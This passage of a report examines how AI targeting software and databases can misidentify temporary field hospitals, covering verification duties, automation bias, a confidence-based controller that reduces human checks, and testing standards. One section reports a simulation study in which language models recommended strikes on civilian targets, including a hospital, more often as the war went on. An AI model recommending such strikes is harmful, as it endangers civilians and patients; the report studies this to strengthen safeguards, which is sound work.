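The unchanged label is dangerously wrong on 10 March. Changing it to "hospital" corrects the record for the sports ground, but if the label covers the whole base, the headquarters and vehicle park are also marked as a hospital. By 25 March the "hospital" label is out of date, and a planner who discovers that may start to doubt other hospital entries.

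The dated record treats the base and the hospital as separate objects. For a query on date *t*, with a start date *s* and a planned end date *e*, its rules could be:

- If *t* is before *s*, use the previous entry for the ground.
- If *t* is from *s* to *e*, return "medical" and the date of the last confirmation.
- If *t* is after *e*, return "unknown" until someone records newer evidence of how the ground is being used.

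On 10 March, the software also has to compare the date of the image with the date of the notification. An image of an empty pitch taken on 1 March is consistent with a hospital opening there on 3 March. If the software ignored the dates, it might count the image as evidence against the notification and lower the confidence score while the hospital was full of patients.

The entry's expiry on 20 March shows only that the planned period has ended. In this example the hospital has gone, but the database would look the same if heavy fighting had kept it there and nobody had sent an extension. Suppose one hospital in five stayed at least five days longer than planned. If a rule changed expired entries to "military", one in five of those entries would still be a working hospital five days after expiry.

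The base around the hospital makes this error more likely. Many databases let an object inherit properties from whatever contains it, so when the hospital's entry expires, the sports ground could automatically become "military" again because it is inside the base. Many also treat missing facts as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, so "no current record of a hospital" becomes "no hospital". For medical sites, the software should use an open-world assumption, which treats missing facts as unknown, and block the sports ground from inheriting the base's label until someone has checked the site.

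A message that the hospital left on 20 March would not mean that the site had become military. The army might have started parking tanks there, or another medical unit might have moved in, and only evidence from after the departure could show which. Even then, labelling the site "military" would not be a legal finding that an attacker may strike it.

Marking a site "unknown" also matters for strikes on the rest of the base. Suppose the planner on 25 March wants to hit a headquarters 150 metres from the sports ground. A search for nearby medical sites would return nothing if it covered only current hospitals, so it should also include every unknown site with a recent medical history. The planner can then request a new image or ask the go-between whether the hospital has moved.

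Unknown entries will pile up if nobody resolves them, and an army could leave old hospital notifications open to make its base harder to attack. The database should therefore send the hospital a reminder before its planned end date and list the site for new imagery soon afterwards. Staff who cannot keep up will be tempted to clear the backlog by changing every old entry to "military", so the software should block that change unless they attach newer evidence.

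## Human checking and testing before a strike

Marking a site "unknown" in a database protects a field hospital only if someone finds out what is there before an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Customary law very likely contains the same duty, which would also bind states outside the Protocol.

### Verifying a target that software has proposed

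In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) works out what this duty involves when a program suggests the target. Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an armed force must take a precaution if the expected benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, which may be delay, extra staff or real targets escaping. On this reading, a commander can't reject a check merely because it takes time.

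Wolf divides the use of such software into stages and argues that the duty applies to all of them, because a mistake at any stage can put a protected object on the target list. For a program that looks for enemy depots and headquarters, the stages would be:

- *Legal qualification.* Lawyers and commanders decide which classes of object they may attack. "Everything inside the base" is too broad a class if the base contains a hospital.
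- *Choice of method.* The command decides whether people, software or both will sort the sites.
- *Choice of features.* Developers or analysts choose the signs that mark a site as a depot or headquarters.
- *Classification.* The program applies those signs, and a person accepts or rejects the result.
- *Identification and location.* Someone matches the chosen target to a place on the ground, which is where the Kunduz crew went wrong.

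The choice of features is especially important for a field hospital. A depot is a military objective because an army keeps ammunition in it, but a program usually detects only indirect signs, such as trucks and guards. Wolf calls these proxy features, and a field hospital has many of the same ones. A program can combine many weak proxies into a strong one, and it can also include signs that something is not a target. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person with nine suspicious features has a 90 per cent probability of being a target, but a tenth feature cuts that to 0.1 per cent. Stretchers or a recent notification could similarly lower the probability for a group of tents, provided the developers included them as features.

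As a first precaution, Wolf suggests measuring how often the program proposes something that is not a target, because nobody can judge the value of further checks without that figure. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a check that halves the errors removes 100 of them, but if only 10 are wrong, it removes 5. The check may still be worth making in the second case, especially if one of those five proposals is a full hospital.

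A reviewer can catch an error in a program's proposal in two ways. They can run a plausibility test, looking at some of the program's own data to judge whether the result seems right, or they can check a feature the program has not used. Wolf's example comes from press reports about Lavender, an Israeli program said to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Staff reportedly checked only that the person was male. Wolf acknowledges that the accuracy of these reports is disputed. For a field hospital, new evidence is likely to be more useful than a second look at the image that misled the program.

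### Checks that could reveal a temporary hospital

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, CNA researchers Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) found that in about half of the incidents they analysed, the military had attacked civilians after mistaking them for a target. The US military had assumed that civilians in Afghanistan died mainly because they were near a valid target. More precise weapons do not prevent misidentification, so the identity of the target deserves close attention before a strike.

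Five checks could expose the mistake when the target is a temporary medical facility.

| Check | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh image | Tents or vehicles that arrived after the target file was written | The tents are visible but look like a camp |
| Observation over time | Ambulances, stretchers, wounded people arriving from the front | Staff unload patients under cover |
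| Second independent source | A medical use that the first source missed | Both sources rely on the same old record |
| Query to health agencies | A clinic that no military database contains | The agency does not know about an army's own hospital |
| Review by someone looking for civilian use | An innocent explanation for the suspicious signs | The reviewer has no power to delay the attack |

Lewis and Ilachinski propose software for the first check. It would compare the image that planners used to estimate civilian harm with a newer one and mark differences, such as extra vehicles near a building. This is easier than recognising a hospital, because the program only has to detect that something has changed. An analyst would still have to find out what any new tents were for.

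Watching a site helps only if the observers know what to look for. The crew at Kunduz watched a working hospital for 68 minutes, saw nine men there and took it for a hostile compound. A list of the signs of a medical facility, kept beside the screen, might have prompted them to ask different questions. At a tented hospital, observers may also need to watch at dusk or through the night, when the ambulances come.

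Two sources are independent only if they don't share an origin. Suppose each source is wrong about a site one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If the second source copied its label from the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the planner will be more confident for no good reason. At Minab, a second system that had imported the "Guard facility" label would not have been an independent check.

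Planners could learn of a clinic that opened last week by asking a health ministry, a United Nations body or a medical charity. But asking about one set of coordinates may reveal where the attack will fall. Planners could instead ask for every medical site in a whole district, or ask routinely so that no single request stands out. The answer may take hours or days, so this check suits planned targeting. It should never count as clearance, since some medics will refuse to share their locations.

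The last check is to assign one reviewer to look for civilian use. Most people in the targeting process are trying to find targets, so they naturally ask whether the evidence fits a military site. The reviewer asks what else the site could be and what evidence would show it. The US civilian-harm teams did similar work before the cuts that preceded Minab. The reviewer also needs a way to hold the strike while someone finds the answer. At Kunduz, the sensor operator raised the right doubt, but it never reached anyone who could resolve it.

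Some evidence suggests that changes in procedure save lives. After CNA's analysis in Afghanistan, commanders revised their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. However, CNA had helped to design the changes, and other conditions in the war may also have contributed to the fall.

Lewis and Ilachinski also found that after an urgent threat to friendly troops had passed, crews sometimes kept attacking without the approval that a non-urgent attack required. A claim of self-defence can therefore bypass every check in the table. Commanders reduced the problem by limiting self-defence strikes to the immediate threat.

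### How long the checks take

Checking 1,000 targets takes 500 working hours at 30 minutes each, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. Finishing in a single eight-hour shift would take 63 people for the longer check or 11 for the shorter one.

Even the thorough check is feasible if it is spread over a longer period. Ten people working eight hours a day would finish 500 hours of checking in just over six days, and the operation that included Minab took months to plan. One person, as in CENTCOM's reduced civilian-harm team, would need about 62 working days.

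These figures cover only the time people spend working, not the wait for satellite images. A satellite may not pass over the site until the next day, and cloud may hide the site when it does. An early check also goes out of date. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, puts planned targeting in US Army practice at 24 to 96 hours before an operation, and a charity can put up a clinic in an afternoon. Planners therefore need a thorough check early on and a short one just before the attack to see whether anything has changed.

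Software could help staff decide how long to spend checking each target. Suppose a program compares old and new images of all 1,000 targets and finds changes at 100. Staff spend 30 minutes on each of those and 5 minutes on each of the other 900, a total of 125 hours. A hospital in a converted barracks might look unchanged from above and get only the short check, so planners should also assign the longer check to sites with a history of medical use or a recent notification.

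### Automation bias

A reviewer with five minutes to assess a high-confidence proposal may do little more than approve it. Wolf writes that human operators can correct the software's errors but can also introduce new ones through automation bias. He expects the quality of review to depend on the time available, the operators' training and working hours, and how well they understand the system.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are medical sites. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them leave 4 on the list. If the software's label makes the reviewers less careful and they catch only 40 per cent, 12 remain. In both cases, headquarters could report that a person had approved every target.

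These percentages are invented. Wolf names automation bias as a central concern but reports no experiment that measures it. Officials said that CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven, but their testimony covers only one headquarters and has no comparison group. It makes automation bias plausible at Minab but does not show how many errors the bias caused there or would cause elsewhere.

An armed force could directly measure how much a program's wrong labels mislead its analysts. Trained analysts would examine images of confirmed field hospitals and military camps under the time limit they have in an operation. One group would see only the images, and another would also see the program's label and its confidence, including some wrong labels. If the second group missed more of the wrongly labelled hospitals, the difference would show how much harm the labels did. To reliably detect a fall from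 80 to 60 per cent in the share of these hospitals recognised, each group would have to make about 80 independent judgements of them.

A third group could record its own judgement before seeing the label. If this group missed fewer hospitals than the second, the army could reduce these errors just by changing the order in which information appears on the screen. Supervisors could also add known medical sites to the daily queue during an exercise and count how many the reviewers approve for attack.

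### Letting confidence decide who checks

Some military researchers want people to check less when the software is confident. Lowrance and colleagues, at the US Army War College, expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for analysts to inspect each one at every stage. They propose a controller that sets the amount of human involvement for each target based on the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial.

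The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. It works in three steps:

1. It sorts each input into "low", "moderate" and "high". In one example, a confidence of 80 per cent counts as 85 per cent "high" and 15 per cent "moderate".
2. It applies rules for each combination. Low confidence and low risk tolerance call for maximum human involvement, which has the value 1. High confidence and high risk tolerance call for the minimum, which has the value 0.
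3. It averages the results, weighted by how far each rule applies. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum.

With minimum human involvement, software carries out every step except the last, in which an officer reviews the target and authorises the attack. Lowrance and colleagues reserve that final decision for a person in all cases.

Suppose a classifier with no medical category labels a field hospital "military camp" with 80 per cent confidence, and the commander has set risk tolerance to "high". The rule for high confidence has a weight of 0.85 and adds nothing to the average. The rule for moderate confidence has a weight of 0.15, so even if it set human involvement to the maximum, the average could not exceed 0.15. The system would therefore assign the hospital the minimum level of human involvement.

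The controller worked as designed, but its input was misleading. As the earlier tests of classifiers showed, a high percentage may mean only that the other labels fit even worse. Lowrance and colleagues accept that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as winter images given to a program trained on summer ones. They recommend retraining and spot checks of raw images, but the controller removes human checks when the program is confident, even when it is wrong.

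Letting commanders adjust how much risk they accept may not protect temporary hospitals. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a commander might accept little risk in a crowded city and more in a high-intensity battle on mostly open ground. A tented hospital near the front may well stand on open ground during such a battle.

The officer who makes the final decision is a real safeguard, but a lot depends on that officer. Lowrance and colleagues justify fewer checks at earlier stages partly by pointing to this final decision. If nobody has examined the tents before then, the officer receives a finished proposal with a weapon already chosen, and has a few minutes to do the checking that others skipped. Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that busy headquarters pass targets for approval to other headquarters, whose staff may know less about the area.

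Low confidence is still a good reason to add a human check, but a site that is new, has tents, was recently used as a medical facility or has a record that nobody has confirmed lately should get one even when confidence is high. The controller can take more inputs, so developers could add these conditions and make any one of them trigger a check. Lowrance and colleagues have not reported a trial of the controller and leave experiments to future work.

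### Language models that choose targets

A classifier labels a site, but a large language model could recommend what to attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated air war. All three are now well behind the newest models.

In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. The war began when Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. On each turn, every country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from peace talks to missile strikes. The actions included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

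Drinkall mainly measured the average numbers of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets per simulation, and also gave each of these strikes an expected number of deaths. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful if the target meets the definition of a military objective, but they need careful assessment.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
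| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two in three | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one in three | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one in six | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The models could take up to 252 actions (six countries, three actions each, 14 turns), and civilian strikes were a small share of these. But the models chose them more often as the war went on. A civilian strike occurred in 2.5 per cent of the first four turns and 25.3 per cent of the last five. Over the same periods, the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7. A test with one question and one answer could miss this escalation.

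LLaMA-3.1 selected significantly more strikes on civilian targets than Gemini-2.5, but GPT-4o did not clearly differ from either. The three models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets, and the region made little consistent difference.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes, 15 of the 30 actions, may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison. Its expected death figures are rough. The figure for a hospital, 210, is the average of three especially deadly real events that killed 60, 100 and 471 people. The paper also describes the civilian targets inconsistently, including a commercial airport in one list and a school in another.

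For temporary hospitals, the benchmark's most important limit is that it identified the target for the models. The hospital option stated that the strike would destroy a medical complex and end emergency care in the area. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will recommend an attack on a known hospital. A model could get a perfect score and still recommend a strike on a field hospital that a database lists as a barracks. A useful extension would give the model an old military record and a newer report of ambulances, and score whether it requests a check before recommending anything.

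### Testing rules in the United States

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes compulsory tests, run by the Pentagon's director of operational testing, which a targeting program would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to sign a statement that it had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area.

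According to a Just Security article published in 2026, during the campaign against Iran, no specific US rule required targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and no clear standard existed for measuring whether they did. The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI set out ethical principles, and Directive 3000.09 required legal review of autonomous weapons. Policy may have changed since. CENTCOM says it has tightened its own procedures, but tighter procedures are not a public test standard.

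Just Security calls the gap a failure to meet the duty to take precautions. It cites both customary law and Article 57 of the Protocol, but the United States has not ratified the Protocol, so the argument depends on the customary rule. It also writes that emblems "appear to be absent" from military training data. This is an inference, because armed forces rarely publish the data used to train their programs.

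The case for local validation is stronger, because a program trained in one war may treat ordinary behaviour in another as a threat. Just Security mentions two strikes on families or aid workers who had loaded water containers into cars, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023. It suggests that software trained to spot car bombs might have flagged them, but concedes that outsiders cannot know how the targets were chosen. A program could make the same kind of error about a hospital if it had learned in one region that tents and generators always belonged to an army.

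A pass-or-fail rule is easy to enforce, but its value depends on the number of tests. A program that passes 20 out of 20 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It would have to pass about 300 out of 300 to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. Passing every emblem test also doesn't show that a program can recognise an unmarked aid station.

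### A test for temporary hospitals

A test designed for temporary medical facilities would have to cover the whole process, including the records and the people who use them. It could have four parts:

- *Unseen sites.* The hospitals and their surroundings must be new to the program, and some should come from the region and season in which the army plans to use it.
- *Look-alike camps.* For every hospital there should be military camps with the same tents, trucks and generators, as in the training data.
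- *Stale records.* Some hospitals should have a file that still says "barracks" or "empty field". Others should have closed, with the old medical entry still in place.
- *Operational conditions.* The usual staff should work at the usual pace, with the data link down in some runs and a wrong software label in others.

Testers must report missed hospitals separately from false alarms. If a test contains 950 military camps and 50 hospitals, a program that labels everything "military" is 95 per cent accurate but misses every hospital. Testers should also count "unknown" as its own result.

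The overall miss rate can understate the danger to hospitals near military targets. Suppose a program fails to recognise 4 of 80 hospitals in open country and 10 of 20 beside a base. It misses 14 per cent of the hospitals overall, but half of those beside a base. An army that intends to strike bases needs the second figure before it uses the program.

The test should count how many hospitals remain on the strike list after all the human checks. If the program misses ten and reviewers catch nine, the army knows it depends heavily on those reviewers. It would need to test again before using fewer reviewers or giving them less time. Any approval to use the program in a particular area should expire when the season changes or the front moves.

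### Restricting targets and areas

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of military technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that an army may still be able to lawfully use a weapon that fails this test because it cannot recognise hospitals at all. He points out that a rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. The law places the duty to distinguish on the people who attack, so a weapon's limitations restrict where and how they may use it but do not make the weapon itself unlawful.

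Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work alongside the soldiers. Wood supposes that the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside, while a small armed drone would kill every soldier but only three to five civilians. Those civilians would die because the drone's software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too. The attacker may even be obliged to use the drone, since the law requires the less harmful means where that is feasible.

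An autonomous weapon that can recognise tanks but not hospitals might be used against an army base 200 metres from a field hospital. If its operators limit it to tanks inside the base's fence for the next 20 minutes, and have just checked that the hospital is outside, Wood's argument is convincing, because the weapon does not need to recognise a hospital it cannot reach. The operators must still consider blast, fragments and the chance that the weapon drifts off course.

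The argument weakens as the limits loosen. If the weapon may attack any vehicle or tent within 300 metres of the base, the hospital is inside the area and fits the target description. The weapon's operators know this, so the attack would very probably be unlawful. Even restricting the weapon to armoured vehicles could fail if medics use an armoured van as an ambulance, as some do in Ukraine. Wood's most persuasive examples are warships and incoming missiles, which have no close civilian counterpart, whereas an army's tents and trucks have many.

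Human Rights Watch and other groups that oppose autonomous weapons doubt that these weapons can reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood considers the objection that civilian deaths from the drone, unlike those from a bombing, are not incidental, because the weapon itself selected the victims. He replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases, and that a machine cannot commit an attack of its own because it only executes a process.

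That reply works less well for the hospital, which is a separate protected object 200 metres away, whereas the civilians in Wood's example are inside a military objective. If a weapon selects the hospital's tents instead of the base's tanks, the result is hard to describe as incidental harm from an attack on the base. The attacker would have to show that nothing in the choice of targets, area and time made this foreseeable.

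A more practical objection is that a restriction depends on accurate information. Operators who do not know that a hospital opened yesterday may include it in the area where the system can strike. Wood notes that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, but they cannot rely on ignorance they could have avoided. Wolf quotes the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets.

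The time limit therefore matters as much as the boundary. If a weapon searches for 20 minutes after a fresh check, there is little time for a hospital to appear. If it searches for two days, medics could pitch their tents inside the permitted area while it is in the air, and no one would look at the site again before the weapon fired.
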